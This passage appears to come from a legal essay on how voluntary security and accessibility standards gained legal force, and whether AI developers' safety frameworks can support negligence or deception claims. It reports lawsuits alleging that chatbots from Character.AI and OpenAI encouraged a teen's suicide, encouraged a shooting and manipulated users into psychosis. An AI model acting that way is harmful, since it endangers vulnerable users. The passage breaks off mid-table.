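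The FFIEC guidance came close to defining the legal standard in this case, partly because both sides agreed that it applied. A judge might have given it less weight if one side had objected. Even before these appeals, banks had reason to take the guidance seriously. The FFIEC issued a supplement in June 2011 that advised banks not to rely on any single control, and Fryzel, a banking lawyer, warned that the supplement might become the new legal minimum because courts had relied on the 2005 version.

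### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014, after a presidential order directed it to work with industry on protecting critical infrastructure. The framework is the closest counterpart to the AI RMF. It lists outcomes under broad functions, such as Protect and Detect. One outcome in the 2018 version reads, in full, "Data-at-rest is protected." Each organization decides how to protect stored data and how well. Federal agencies have had to use the framework since 2017, but private companies generally don't have to.

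Customers or employees who wanted to use such a document against a company that lost their data first had to show that the company owed them a duty to protect it. Many courts doubted that companies had this duty. In Pennsylvania, someone stole the Social Security numbers, bank details and other records of all 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a hospital system. According to the employees' suit, thieves used the data to file false tax returns. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2015. He reasoned that there were no generally accepted standards of care for protecting data, and that expert witnesses and juries were a poor way to develop them. He also feared that recognizing a duty would lead to hundreds of thousands of lawsuits.

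The Pennsylvania Supreme Court disagreed in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). UPMC had required its employees to provide the information and stored it on an internet-connected system, allegedly without adequate security. The court applied an old rule that anyone whose actions create a risk must take reasonable care. It held that the thief's crime did not cancel UPMC's duty, because a company that stores such data carelessly should realize that someone might steal it. The court also rejected the argument that employees could not sue for purely financial losses.

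Ropes & Gray (2019), a law firm, described the decision as the first by a state supreme court to formally recognize this duty. The decision did not specify what security would have been adequate. The case later settled for $2.65 million, so no jury decided that question.

*Dittman* would help the patient in the Larkfield example, who also has to explain why a company should be liable for a criminal's actions. Larkfield could reply that it had no dealings with the patient, unlike UPMC, which had a relationship with its employees.

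Plaintiffs' lawyers have used the Cybersecurity Framework to fill the gap that *Dittman* left. Complaints in data breach suits often include nearly the same paragraph, which lists a dozen or more of the framework's outcomes by code number and alleges that the defendant met none of them. Many also cite the Center for Internet Security's list of recommended controls and the FTC's advice to businesses. Lawyers usually write this paragraph before seeing any of the company's records, so it often reveals little about what went wrong.

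Judges have mostly considered these allegations when a company asks them to dismiss a suit before trial. At that stage, a claim that the company ignored recognized security standards can help make carelessness plausible. Cases that survive usually settle, and others fail because the plaintiff can't show a real injury. No published decision seems to have treated the framework as the standard of care. The framework has gained more formal force from state legislatures such as Ohio's, which offer a defense to companies that follow it.

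In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), agency guidance had a different role. The FTC sued the hotel company for an unfair business practice, alleging that hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009, took more than 619,000 customers' card details, and caused over $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. Wyndham objected that the FTC had never issued a rule on what security the law required, so it had no fair notice that it was breaking the law.

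The Third Circuit rejected this objection. The FTC was asking the judges to apply the statute themselves, not to defer to an agency interpretation, so Wyndham needed only fair warning that the statute could cover its conduct. The test under the statute is whether a practice causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. Courts applying it weigh costs and risks, much as they do under Hand's formula. According to the FTC, Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points in its network and left its security weak even after hackers had broken in.

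The court also pointed to a guidebook on protecting personal information that the FTC sent out in 2007. In it, the FTC advised businesses against many of the failures it later accused Wyndham of, though it did not describe any particular practice as legally required. The FTC had also published its complaints and settlements with other companies. The guidebook made it much harder for Wyndham to argue that the lawsuit came as a surprise, though it did not prove that the company had broken the law. An AI developer accused of ignoring published advice on testing could face the same difficulty.

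Wyndham settled in December 2015 and agreed to a court order that required yearly audits against the payment card industry's security standard, which made that private standard binding on Wyndham. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC security order in *LabMD v. FTC* because it was too vague to enforce.

### Security requirements for defense contractors

Defense contractors hold a lot of sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings of aircraft parts. In 2015, NIST published Special Publication 800-171 on how organizations outside the government should protect it. The version that defense contracts have relied on contains 110 requirements. One requires contractors to use government-validated encryption when protecting this information. That requirement leaves much less room for argument than "Data-at-rest is protected."

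NIST cannot impose SP 800-171 on anyone, but the Defense Department can require it in its contracts. A standard clause required contractors holding controlled unclassified information to implement the requirements by the end of 2017. Since late 2020, many have also had to score themselves and file the result with the department. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance. The lowest possible score is −203.

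A false score can amount to fraud under the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 after suppliers cheated the Union Army. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 per claim. An invoice can be a false claim even if the goods arrived on time and worked. For example, a contractor might agree to protect the department's drawings, skip half of the requirements, file a score showing that it met nearly all of them, and then bill for its work. The government would have paid partly for security it never received.

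The government has to prove several things in such a case:

- **A falsehood.** The contractor made a false statement, or asked for payment in a way that misled the government by leaving out its failure to comply.
- **Knowledge.** The contractor knew the truth, deliberately avoided learning it, or recklessly disregarded it. An honest mistake about a technical requirement is not enough.
- **Materiality.** The failure would have mattered to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a contract term is not material just because the government labels it a condition of payment. If officials knew about a failure and paid anyway, that is strong evidence that it did not matter to them.

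The government does not have to show that a hacker got in or stole anything, but it must prove its loss to recover triple damages.

A private person who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps between 15 and 30 percent of the money recovered. This gives a company's own security staff, who are likely to know when a score is false, a financial reason to report it. In October 2021 the Justice Department announced an initiative to use the act against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity. The following settlements all involved claims that a contractor had failed to meet its security obligations:

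| Contractor | Settlement | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Penn State University | $1.25 million, October 2024 | It failed to implement required controls on 15 defense and space contracts, and misstated when it would fix the gaps |
| MORSECORP | $4.6 million, March 2025 | It reported a score of 104 and did not promptly correct it after a consultant calculated −142 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million, May 2025 | Raytheon used a noncompliant internal network for work on 29 contracts and subcontracts |
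| Aero Turbine and its investor, Gallant Capital | $1.75 million, July 2025 | They left controls out and let unauthorized people have sensitive files |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000, September 2025 | A laboratory had no antivirus software, and the score of 98 did not describe a real system in use |
| Swiss Automation | $421,234, December 2025 | It failed to protect drawings of parts it made for defense suppliers |

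MORSECORP's case shows why the score matters, since a lawyer would have little trouble explaining the discrepancy in its scores to a jury. The company's reported 104 meant that it had lost six of a possible 313 points, while the consultant's figure meant that it had lost 252. The company corrected its score almost a year later, three months after it received a government subpoena.

These settlements did not establish that any of the contractors broke the law. Judges have ruled on only a few such cases, the best known of which involved the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne. In 2019 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a former employee's suit because the company, although it had told the government about some of its security problems, had allegedly not revealed their full extent. Aerojet settled for $9 million in 2022, after the trial had begun.

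In November 2025 the Defense Department began phasing in a certification program that requires many contractors to pass an assessment before they can win a contract. A contractor with poor security can now lose business without a lawsuit.

### Web accessibility

The World Wide Web Consortium, an international body that writes technical standards for the web, publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). The guidelines explain how to make a website work for people who, for example, cannot see the screen or use a mouse. Blind people often use screen readers, programs that read a page aloud, but these can't describe a picture unless the site's designer has attached a text description.

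Many of the criteria are exact enough to test by computer. For ordinary text, a site that meets the middle level, called AA, needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between the text and its background:

contrast ratio = (L₁ + 0.05) ÷ (L₂ + 0.05)

L₁ is the brightness of the lighter color and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 to 1. One common gray on a white background fails with a ratio of 4.48, while a gray one shade darker passes with 4.54.

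The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 requires businesses open to the public to serve people with disabilities, but Congress passed it before most businesses had websites. Guillermo Robles, who is blind, sued Domino's Pizza in 2016 because he couldn't order a pizza through its website or app using a screen reader. He asked the court to order the company to follow the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.0. The trial judge dismissed the suit on the ground that the Justice Department had never specified what the law required of websites.

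The Ninth Circuit revived the lawsuit in *Robles v. Domino's Pizza* (2019). It held that the ADA covered the company's website and app because they connected customers to its restaurants. It also held that Domino's had fair notice, because the Justice Department had said since 1996 that the act applied to websites. The Constitution entitled the company to notice of its duty, the court said, but "not a blueprint for compliance." Robles did not claim that departing from WCAG was illegal in itself, but the court said that a judge who found that Domino's had violated the ADA could order it to meet WCAG as a remedy. In 2021 the trial judge ordered Domino's to do so and awarded Robles $4,000 under a California law.

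Other courts have been less receptive. In 2021 the Eleventh Circuit ruled that a supermarket chain's website was not itself covered by the ADA, though it later withdrew the decision because the case had become moot. *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026*, a consultant's review of recent rulings, still concludes that the result of a web accessibility case depends on where the plaintiff files it (Nakata, 2026).

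Plaintiffs continue to sue over website accessibility. The tracking site Accessibility.com counted 160 federal suits in its *October 2026 website accessibility lawsuit report* (2026). Of the 92 it examined closely, 97 percent came from people who had sued before, and a single law firm had filed 34 percent. One plaintiff had brought 117 earlier cases. A plaintiff who sues a private business under the ADA can win a court order and lawyer's fees but no damages, so lawyers often add claims under state law. Defenders of these suits see them as the main way the law gets enforced, while businesses complain that a few firms are collecting settlements. The risk of being sued gives businesses a strong reason to follow WCAG, even though no federal regulation requires them to.

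Such a regulation does cover state and local governments. The Justice Department first asked for comments on web accessibility rules in 2010, withdrew its proposals in 2017, and issued a final rule in April 2024. The rule incorporates by reference WCAG 2.1 at level AA, as published in June 2018. Governments serving 50,000 or more people originally had until April 24, 2026, to comply.

Four days before that deadline, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave everyone another year. Larger governments now have until April 26, 2027, and smaller ones and special districts, such as water districts, have until April 26, 2028. The department wrote that it had overestimated the staff and technology governments had, and that generative AI could not yet reliably fix inaccessible pages at scale. The new dates still seem to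 be in force, since *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement* (Sims, 2026) urged governments in November 2026 to use the extra time to get their purchasing right.

The department also complained that the 2018 text links to explanatory pages that the consortium can change at any time, so governments might face liability without fair notice. This resembles the argument that Domino's lost. The complaint seems overstated, because the consortium treats the explanatory pages as help with the criteria, not as part of them. But the department may still propose substantive changes to the rule before the new deadlines. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026) suggests that what the department does could influence a future rule for private businesses.

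### Why some of these standards became binding

| Standard | What gave it force | Who enforces it | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFIEC login guidance (2005) | State laws that shift losses to customers only if security is commercially reasonable | Customers who lost money, and bank examiners | A judge's main benchmark by 2014, though following it was no guarantee of winning |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework (2014) | For most companies, only the general duty of care | Data breach plaintiffs | Evidence, mostly in complaints |
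| NIST SP 800-171 (2015) | Defense contracts | The Justice Department and whistleblowers | A duty enforceable in itself |
| WCAG (version 2.0 in 2008, 2.1 in 2018) | The ADA, and the 2024 rule for governments | Private plaintiffs and the Justice Department | A remedy judges can order against businesses, and a requirement for governments from 2027 |

The most useful contrast for AI is between the two NIST documents. They were published less than two years apart, and neither bound private companies on its own. But the Defense Department made SP 800-171 a condition of contracts worth billions of dollars, and the False Claims Act exposed contractors to penalties and whistleblower lawsuits. Most private companies faced no comparable pressure to follow the Cybersecurity Framework.

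Precise wording helped, but was not enough to make a standard binding. WCAG had set exact contrast ratios for more than fifteen years before any federal regulation required state and local governments to meet them. The FFIEC guidance was much looser, yet it influenced the outcome of large cases because Article 4A required judges to consider what banks generally did. Precision seems to matter most once a standard has a law or contract behind it, because it makes violations easy to prove. Software can find many WCAG failures in seconds, which helps explain how one law firm can file so many suits.

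A standard is also more exposed to a change of administration if only an agency can enforce it, as employers have seen with the EEOC's guidance. By contrast, the Justice Department wrote that it could not simply decline to enforce the 2024 web rule, because private citizens could still sue over it. The department could delay the rule only by publicly amending it.

The AI RMF currently looks more like the Cybersecurity Framework than like SP 800-171, and courts have used it even less than the Cybersecurity Framework. A clause in federal purchasing contracts could change that quickly for companies that sell AI to the government. The clause would have to replace the framework's outcomes, such as regular safety evaluation, with pass-or-fail requirements. Otherwise a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a claim of compliance was false.

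## Can an AI company's own safety policy be used against it after an injury?

Most of the standards described so far came from outside the company being sued. But an AI company writes its own frontier safety framework, so it can hardly argue that it didn't know about it or that the framework was meant for a different kind of business.

An injured plaintiff can offer an AI company's safety policy as evidence of what a careful developer does, much like an industry standard. She can also argue that the company, by promising a precaution, took on a legal duty to carry it out with care, even if the law did not otherwise require the precaution. Courts generally admit the policy as evidence, though they disagree about what a jury may do with it. They are much more reluctant to accept the argument about duty.

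### Police manuals in California

In January 1962 a Los Angeles police officer hurrying to a suspected bank robbery hit Arthur Dillenbeck's car at an intersection. Dillenbeck died two days later. Several witnesses testified that he had the green light. The department's training bulletins advised officers to slow to about 15 miles an hour when crossing a blind intersection against the signal, and the officer said he had driven at a steady 30. The trial judge would not let the jury see the bulletins, and the jury found for the city.

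In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), Dillenbeck's family won their appeal to the California Supreme Court. The court reasoned that an employer's safety rule reflects "an informed judgment" about which precautions are practical in that line of work, which helps jurors who otherwise have only the vague idea of due care to go on. It rejected the city's hearsay objection because the rule was the city's own statement. The city also objected that its bulletins were only advice and left officers some discretion, but the court held that this did not matter if a guideline was specific enough to show how the employer had balanced safety against getting the job done. The city could still tell jurors that it had written a rule out of "an excess of caution," and they could give the rule as little weight as they liked.

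Another part of the decision could matter to AI developers, who know more about their models than anyone else. If the officer's training had taught him more about the risks of using a siren than an ordinary driver knows, the jury should compare him with a careful person who had the same knowledge.

In *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol* (2001), the same court held that jurors could use the patrol's safety manual to decide whether an officer had been careless, but that under a California statute a violation of the manual would not raise a presumption of negligence. A motorcycle officer had pulled over a speeding car in the center median of a freeway. Minutes later a pickup truck drifted into the median and hit the car, seriously injuring a man and three girls. Under the manual, officers "should" get drivers to stop on the right shoulder. A training officer testified that "should," unlike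 "shall," left the choice to the officer, while a former officer read the same passage as mandatory. The court left that disagreement to a jury.

The court also refused to let the truck driver's carelessness excuse the officer, since an inattentive driver was one of the main dangers he had to protect the passengers from. The patient suing the invented company Larkfield could similarly argue that a criminal's misuse of the model should not excuse Larkfield for skipping the outside testers' test, since those testers look for ways to misuse a model.

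But she would need to establish Larkfield's duty of care from a source other than its policy. In *Minch v. Department of California Highway Patrol* (2006), a state appeals court ruled that the patrol's manual could help prove a breach if the officers already owed the plaintiff a duty, but that the manual did not create one.

### Rules stricter than the law requires

Ruth Ann Wright slipped in a puddle in the outdoor garden area of a Wal-Mart in Carmel, Indiana. The store's manuals required employees to deal with spills quickly and never leave one unattended, and her lawyer read those passages to the jury. The judge told jurors that breaking these rules tended to show the degree of care that Wal-Mart recognized as ordinary. The jury assessed her damages at $600,000, reduced to $420,000 for her share of the fault.

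Wal-Mart won a new trial in the Indiana Supreme Court's *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002). Both sides had agreed that the jury could see Wal-Mart's manuals, and the justices objected only to the trial judge's instruction to the jury. A store may adopt a strict rule for reasons unrelated to safety, such as looking clean to customers. The legal test is also what a reasonably careful person would do, whatever the defendant believes. The justices noted that, under the same test, a careless company cannot defend itself by showing that it thought its conduct was reasonable.

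New York's highest court went further in *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera* (2005). In December 2001, Estelle Gilson stood up at the Metropolitan Opera to let a man with Parkinson's disease reach his seat after the second act had begun and the lights were down. He lost his balance and fell onto her, and she fell down four steps. Under the opera's staff rules, ushers should have escorted him with a flashlight. The court ruled against Gilson six to one, holding that the rule went "beyond the standard of ordinary care" and could not be a basis for liability. The dissenting judge would have let a jury decide whether the ushers had acted reasonably.

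In *Pomahac v TrizecHahn 1065 Ave. of Ams., LLC* (2009), a New York appeals court accepted that a company's failure to follow its own policy may be some evidence of negligence, unless the policy requires more than reasonable care. This test is hard to apply because a judge may have to decide what reasonable care requires before the jury can consider the policy, even though the plaintiff is offering the policy to help answer that question.

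The Michigan Supreme Court took a middle position in *Meyers v. Rieck* (2022). A nursing home patient with a feeding tube had vomited twice in about 90 minutes. The home's standing order required staff to tell a doctor immediately, but the nurse waited at least 20 minutes before trying to call one, and the patient died. The court ruled that breaking the order was not malpractice in itself, but that a jury could consider the order as evidence if the judge explained that it did not set the legal standard. The justices found that courts in other states treat the question almost uniformly.

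They also reasoned that if a company's own rules set the legal standard, it could write a lax rule and avoid liability by following it. Under that approach, an AI developer could escape liability by following a framework with minimal requirements.

Suppose Larkfield had promised the outside test in its own framework. A California jury could weigh the broken promise, and Larkfield would have to persuade the jurors that it had promised more than a careful company needs to do. In Indiana, the patient's lawyer could probably show the jury the framework, but the judge could not describe it as Larkfield's own view of ordinary care. In New York, Larkfield would ask the judge to rule that outside testing goes beyond reasonable care, citing the half of its competitors that skip it.

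### When a promise creates a duty

Someone who has no duty to help but starts helping anyway must take reasonable care. Lawyers call a failure to do so a negligent undertaking. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an older edition of the American Law Institute's summary of tort law, covers it in two sections. Section 323 applies to a person who undertakes to protect the plaintiff directly. Section 324A applies to a person who performs a service for someone else and should recognize that it is necessary to protect third parties, as when an engineer inspects a landlord's elevators.

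Carelessness is not enough under either section. As the California Supreme Court's *Artiglio v. Corning Inc* (1998) explains, a plaintiff suing under section 324A must also prove one of the following:

- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The defendant had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the injured person.
- The harm happened because the other party or the injured person relied on the defendant.

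Under section 323, only increased risk or reliance will do.

To decide whether a careless job increased the risk, California courts compare the result with what would have happened if the defendant had never undertaken the job. If they compared it with a job done well, every careless job would increase the risk, and the condition would exclude nobody. In the California Court of Appeal's *The Irvine Company LLC v. The Superior Court of Orange County* (2023), a drunk woman sat on the perimeter wall of a shopping center's parking structure and fell several stories. The center's code of conduct banned horseplay, and its owner had hired guards to enforce the code. A guard who was still in training and alone at the security cameras had not noticed her doing cartwheels. The court ruled for the owner because hiring guards had, if anything, made the place safer. The woman also had not relied on the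 guards, since she remembered nothing about being there.

The judges relied on an earlier case that more closely resembles a safety framework. Members of a sorority had agreed with their university to follow safety protocols at parties, including security and a guest list, and then held an open party without them. Two drunk guests assaulted another guest, who sued. He lost because breaking the protocols had only left an existing danger in place, and he could see that nobody was following them.

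The patient would have the same difficulty with Larkfield's promise. By skipping the test, Larkfield left her no worse off than if it had never mentioned testing, and she had probably never read the framework. She would have a better argument if the hospital had been a Larkfield customer and had canceled its own security checks because of the promise.

She may not need this theory. She could rely on *Dittman*, the hospital data breach case, and argue that Larkfield itself created the risk by building and releasing the model. Defendants generally have no duty to prevent other people's wrongdoing, but Choi notes an exception for those who actively increased the danger, so the rule might not protect Larkfield.

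A company's undertaking matters more when its only fault was failing to act. Suppose a developer announced that it reviewed violent conversations and alerted the police, and a user's brother saw a threat on the user's screen but did not report it because he assumed the company would. A victim could then try to prove that the brother relied on the announcement.

In *Artiglio*, women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had never made an implant but had researched the toxicity of silicones for the company that later did. The court upheld judgment for Dow Chemical because it could not have foreseen a risk to these patients when it did the research. An outside laboratory that tests an AI model for a developer is in a similar position, but it would find it much harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable if the developer was about to release the model to millions of people.

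The court added that a volunteer who has helped does not have to keep helping indefinitely. An AI company can therefore probably end an undertaking by openly withdrawing it. A company that quietly stopped would be in a weaker position, because people might still be relying on the old promise.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

OpenAI's rule on release is among the firmest in the current frameworks. In the current version of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that a system with High capability "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk" before deployment. Safeguards are therefore mandatory, but the word "sufficiently" lets OpenAI judge how good they need to be.

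In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. These promises could help a plaintiff, because OpenAI would be breaking its own policy if it lowered its safeguards for this reason without telling anyone.

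Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy contained a stronger promise, "not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless the company's precautions kept the risk "below acceptable levels." Anthropic dropped this promise in 2026, when it split the policy into its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry.

These recommendations can't prove an undertaking, because the company has declined to undertake anything. They may still be good evidence of what reasonable care requires, since they record what a leading developer thinks the industry ought to do. Anthropic would reply that they make sense only if its competitors follow them too, and a California jury could decide whether that was a good enough reason for not following them. Softer wording doesn't necessarily keep a policy out of evidence in California. The Highway Patrol relied on the word "should"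 in a policy there, and the policy was still allowed as evidence.

Two other revisions concern harms closer to those in the current lawsuits. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of risk under its framework and left it to other policies. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

But these frameworks are about disasters. OpenAI's covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a family sued over one death, the company could object that it wrote its framework to prevent something else. New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in 1923, when it gave no weight to a railroad's internal rule partly because the rule was unrelated to the kind of accident that had happened. Policies on how a chatbot should respond to a distressed user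 fit such a lawsuit better.

### The suits over deaths and mental harm

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, along with its founders and Google in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let her claims for wrongful death, negligence and product liability go ahead. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reported that Conway dismissed a claim for intentionally causing emotional distress and all claims against Google's parent company. The defendants had argued that the Constitution's protection of free speech barred the suit, but Conway ruled that they had not shown this at such an early stage, according to Reuters' *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide* (2025).

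The order was more cautious about product liability than some later summaries suggest. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported that the judge treated the app as a product only for claims arising from defects in the app, not from the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She also found that Garcia had properly alleged a duty of care, citing the complaint's many allegations about what the companies knew. That reasoning depended on the companies' alleged knowledge and did not require them to have violated a published policy.

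The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this suit and several others. Fortune (2026) reported that they had not disclosed the terms and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury had decided how much care the companies should have taken.

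The company's own rules are more prominent in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court that August. Their amended complaint compares successive versions of OpenAI's instructions for model behavior and alleges that the company weakened the ones on suicide and self-harm. If a jury accepted this, the older instructions would suggest that OpenAI had once considered a stricter rule practical.

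OpenAI also cites its own safety work in its defense. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an article for the Yale Journal on Regulation, quotes the company's November 2025 answer to the complaint, in which OpenAI stated that GPT-4o had passed "thorough testing," including on user mental health, and cited its public safety scorecard as proof. A company that defends itself this way invites the other side to examine what it tested and how. It is unclear whether a judge has since ruled on these points.

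OpenAI responded differently to a woman who sued it in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In its request to dismiss the suit, OpenAI argues that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plan and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The court does not seem to have ruled yet, and it is unclear whether the plaintiff relies on any OpenAI policy. If the judge accepts that OpenAI had no ordinary duty to warn, the plaintiff would need another basis for a duty, such as an undertaking, with proof of increased risk or reliance.

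Lawyers filed three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. The claims include negligence, product liability and invasion of privacy. The Habib complaint criticizes ChatGPT's safeguards and a design meant to maximize engagement. The family could try to prove these claims without referring to OpenAI's own policies. All three suits are at an early stage. California has also sued OpenAI, and the next section covers that case along with other claims over broken public promises.

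### Does this punish companies for being careful?

A company can avoid having its safety policy quoted against it in court by not writing one. Michigan's highest court recognized this problem in 1904, in a streetcar case that *Meyers v. Rieck* quotes. The court reasoned that if strict rules counted against the company that wrote them, the company would find it in its interest "not to adopt any rules at all."

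Courts in Indiana, New York and Michigan limit the use of internal rules largely because of this worry. California courts trust juries to recognize when a rule goes beyond ordinary care. They have admitted employers' safety rules since at least 1950, and the Highway Patrol still had a detailed manual when its officer made that stop in the median in 1996. This suggests the deterrent is weak, at least for a public agency that has to train its officers.

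Ramakrishnan is more concerned that liability may discourage companies from looking for risks. Test records that reveal a danger can expose a developer to punitive damages and may also help a plaintiff prove that the model caused her injury. Manufacturers of other dangerous products have the same incentive not to look, but regulators push them to test and report. Ramakrishnan considers the lack of a comparable regime for AI especially troubling because the public depends on a few companies to discover what their models can do.

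*Gilson* protects a company whose internal rule was stricter than it needed to be, but not a company that ignored a danger its own tests revealed.

Not looking for dangers also carries risks for developers. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by claiming that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behavior, and he thinks such a defense would invite punitive damages. Developers have argued that they took reasonable precautions, which is hard to show without records. Keeping developers' documents out of court would also hurt plaintiffs more than usual. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent experts on AI testing used to work for the developers or depend on them for access to models, so injured people may struggle to find an expert witness.

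He proposes that a plaintiff who proves that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user's suicide, should be able to take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Plaintiffs would then depend less on a company's policies and test results, so those documents would create less legal risk for the company.

Negligence law also rewards careful companies in a way that strict liability does not. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in harm. The risk is 2 percent without precautions, and the developer can choose among three safety programs. If it had to pay for the harm however careful it had been, it would face these costs:

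| Program | Cost of program | Remaining risk | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected payout | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

The payouts are small because the developer can't lose more than the $5 billion it has. It would therefore choose the basic program, although the advanced one would prevent another $1 billion in expected harm to the public. In a negligence case, a developer that convinced a jury that the advanced program was reasonable would pay no damages, and its total cost would fall to $50 million, less than the cost of the basic program. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law would also encourage the comprehensive program, but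 on these figures a purely self-interested developer would choose the advanced one.

It is hard to tell whether fear of lawsuits has led AI companies to weaken their policies, because any legal advice to do so would be confidential. Och, a lawyer, warns companies that plaintiffs can present a statement of good intentions as a "self-imposed duty." She advises them to keep their policies realistic rather than go without them. When OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their commitments, they cited what competitors might do.

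Ramakrishnan suggests several ways for legislatures to change these incentives. A developer that lost an injury suit could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm and disclose it, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not hiring such evaluators. He doubts these changes would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their models' risks, with outsiders empowered to check that they do.

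## When can a company be sued for breaking a public safety promise?

Adam Raine's parents have to prove that OpenAI's carelessness caused their son's death. A state that accuses a company of deceiving the public doesn't need to show that anyone was injured or have an expert explain what a careful AI developer does. It has to show that what the company did differed from what it told people, so a developer that skips outside testing it never promised may be careless, but it hasn't deceived anyone about the testing.

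### What counts as deception

The main federal law is section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead customers who are behaving reasonably. Material means likely to affect what customers do, such as whether they buy the product. The FTC usually presumes that express claims are material. It does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

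In April 2025, the FTC announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was right only 53 percent of the time on ordinary text. The case didn't require anyone to decide how accurate a careful company would have made the tool. Security promises work the same way. In 2020, the FTC alleged that Zoom had promised customers end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could unlock their meetings. Zoom settled and agreed to run a security program.

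Only the FTC can enforce section 5 of the FTC Act, and a first case usually ends in an order without a fine. Breaking the order is much more expensive. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle allegations that it had violated the order.

Every state has a consumer protection act, and many copy the FTC Act's wording. State attorneys general can usually ask for penalties for a first violation. Many of these acts also let customers sue, though customers often have to show that the deception caused them a loss. A false safety claim can also violate the False Claims Act if the misled customer is the federal government.

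California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public, so the state does not have to find a person who believed the claim. Because the UCL also covers unlawful practices, the state can use it to sue over a violation of almost any other law. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property, a limit voters added in 2004.

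The UCL caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but the total can be large, depending on how a judge counts violations. A California trial judge found that Johnson & Johnson had misled doctors and patients about pelvic mesh implants, and counted about 275,000 violations, at $1,250 each, under the UCL and a related advertising law. In 2022 an appeals court struck out the penalties for oral communications and upheld the rest, which came to about $302 million for roughly 240,000 violations.

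### Is a safety policy advertising?

A developer could object that its safety policy is not an advertisement. Nike made a similar argument about its own public statements. In the 1990s, critics accused the company of using sweatshops in Asia, and it defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university presidents. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco resident, sued under the UCL, alleging that some of these statements were false. Nike answered that it was taking part in a public debate, where the First Amendment protects even some false statements.

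In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled against Nike by four votes to three. It treated Nike's statements as commercial speech because the company was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. The Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but then dismissed it without a decision, and Nike settled for $1.5 million.

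A frontier safety framework also contains factual claims about a company's own operations. A developer can argue that it wrote the framework for governments and researchers, not customers, but that is harder to argue if it publishes the framework on the same website where it advertises its models.

### Puffery

A company is not liable for vague praise, which lawyers call **puffery**, because reasonable customers don't rely on it and nobody can prove it false. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed Co.* (1997), a grass producer sued a rival over its advertisements. The Ninth Circuit considered the slogan "Less is More" puffery, but "50% Less Mowing" was a testable claim, so a court could find it false.

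Suppose each of these sentences appeared in the safety framework of Larkfield, the invented AI company:

| Sentence | Could the state sue if it were untrue? |
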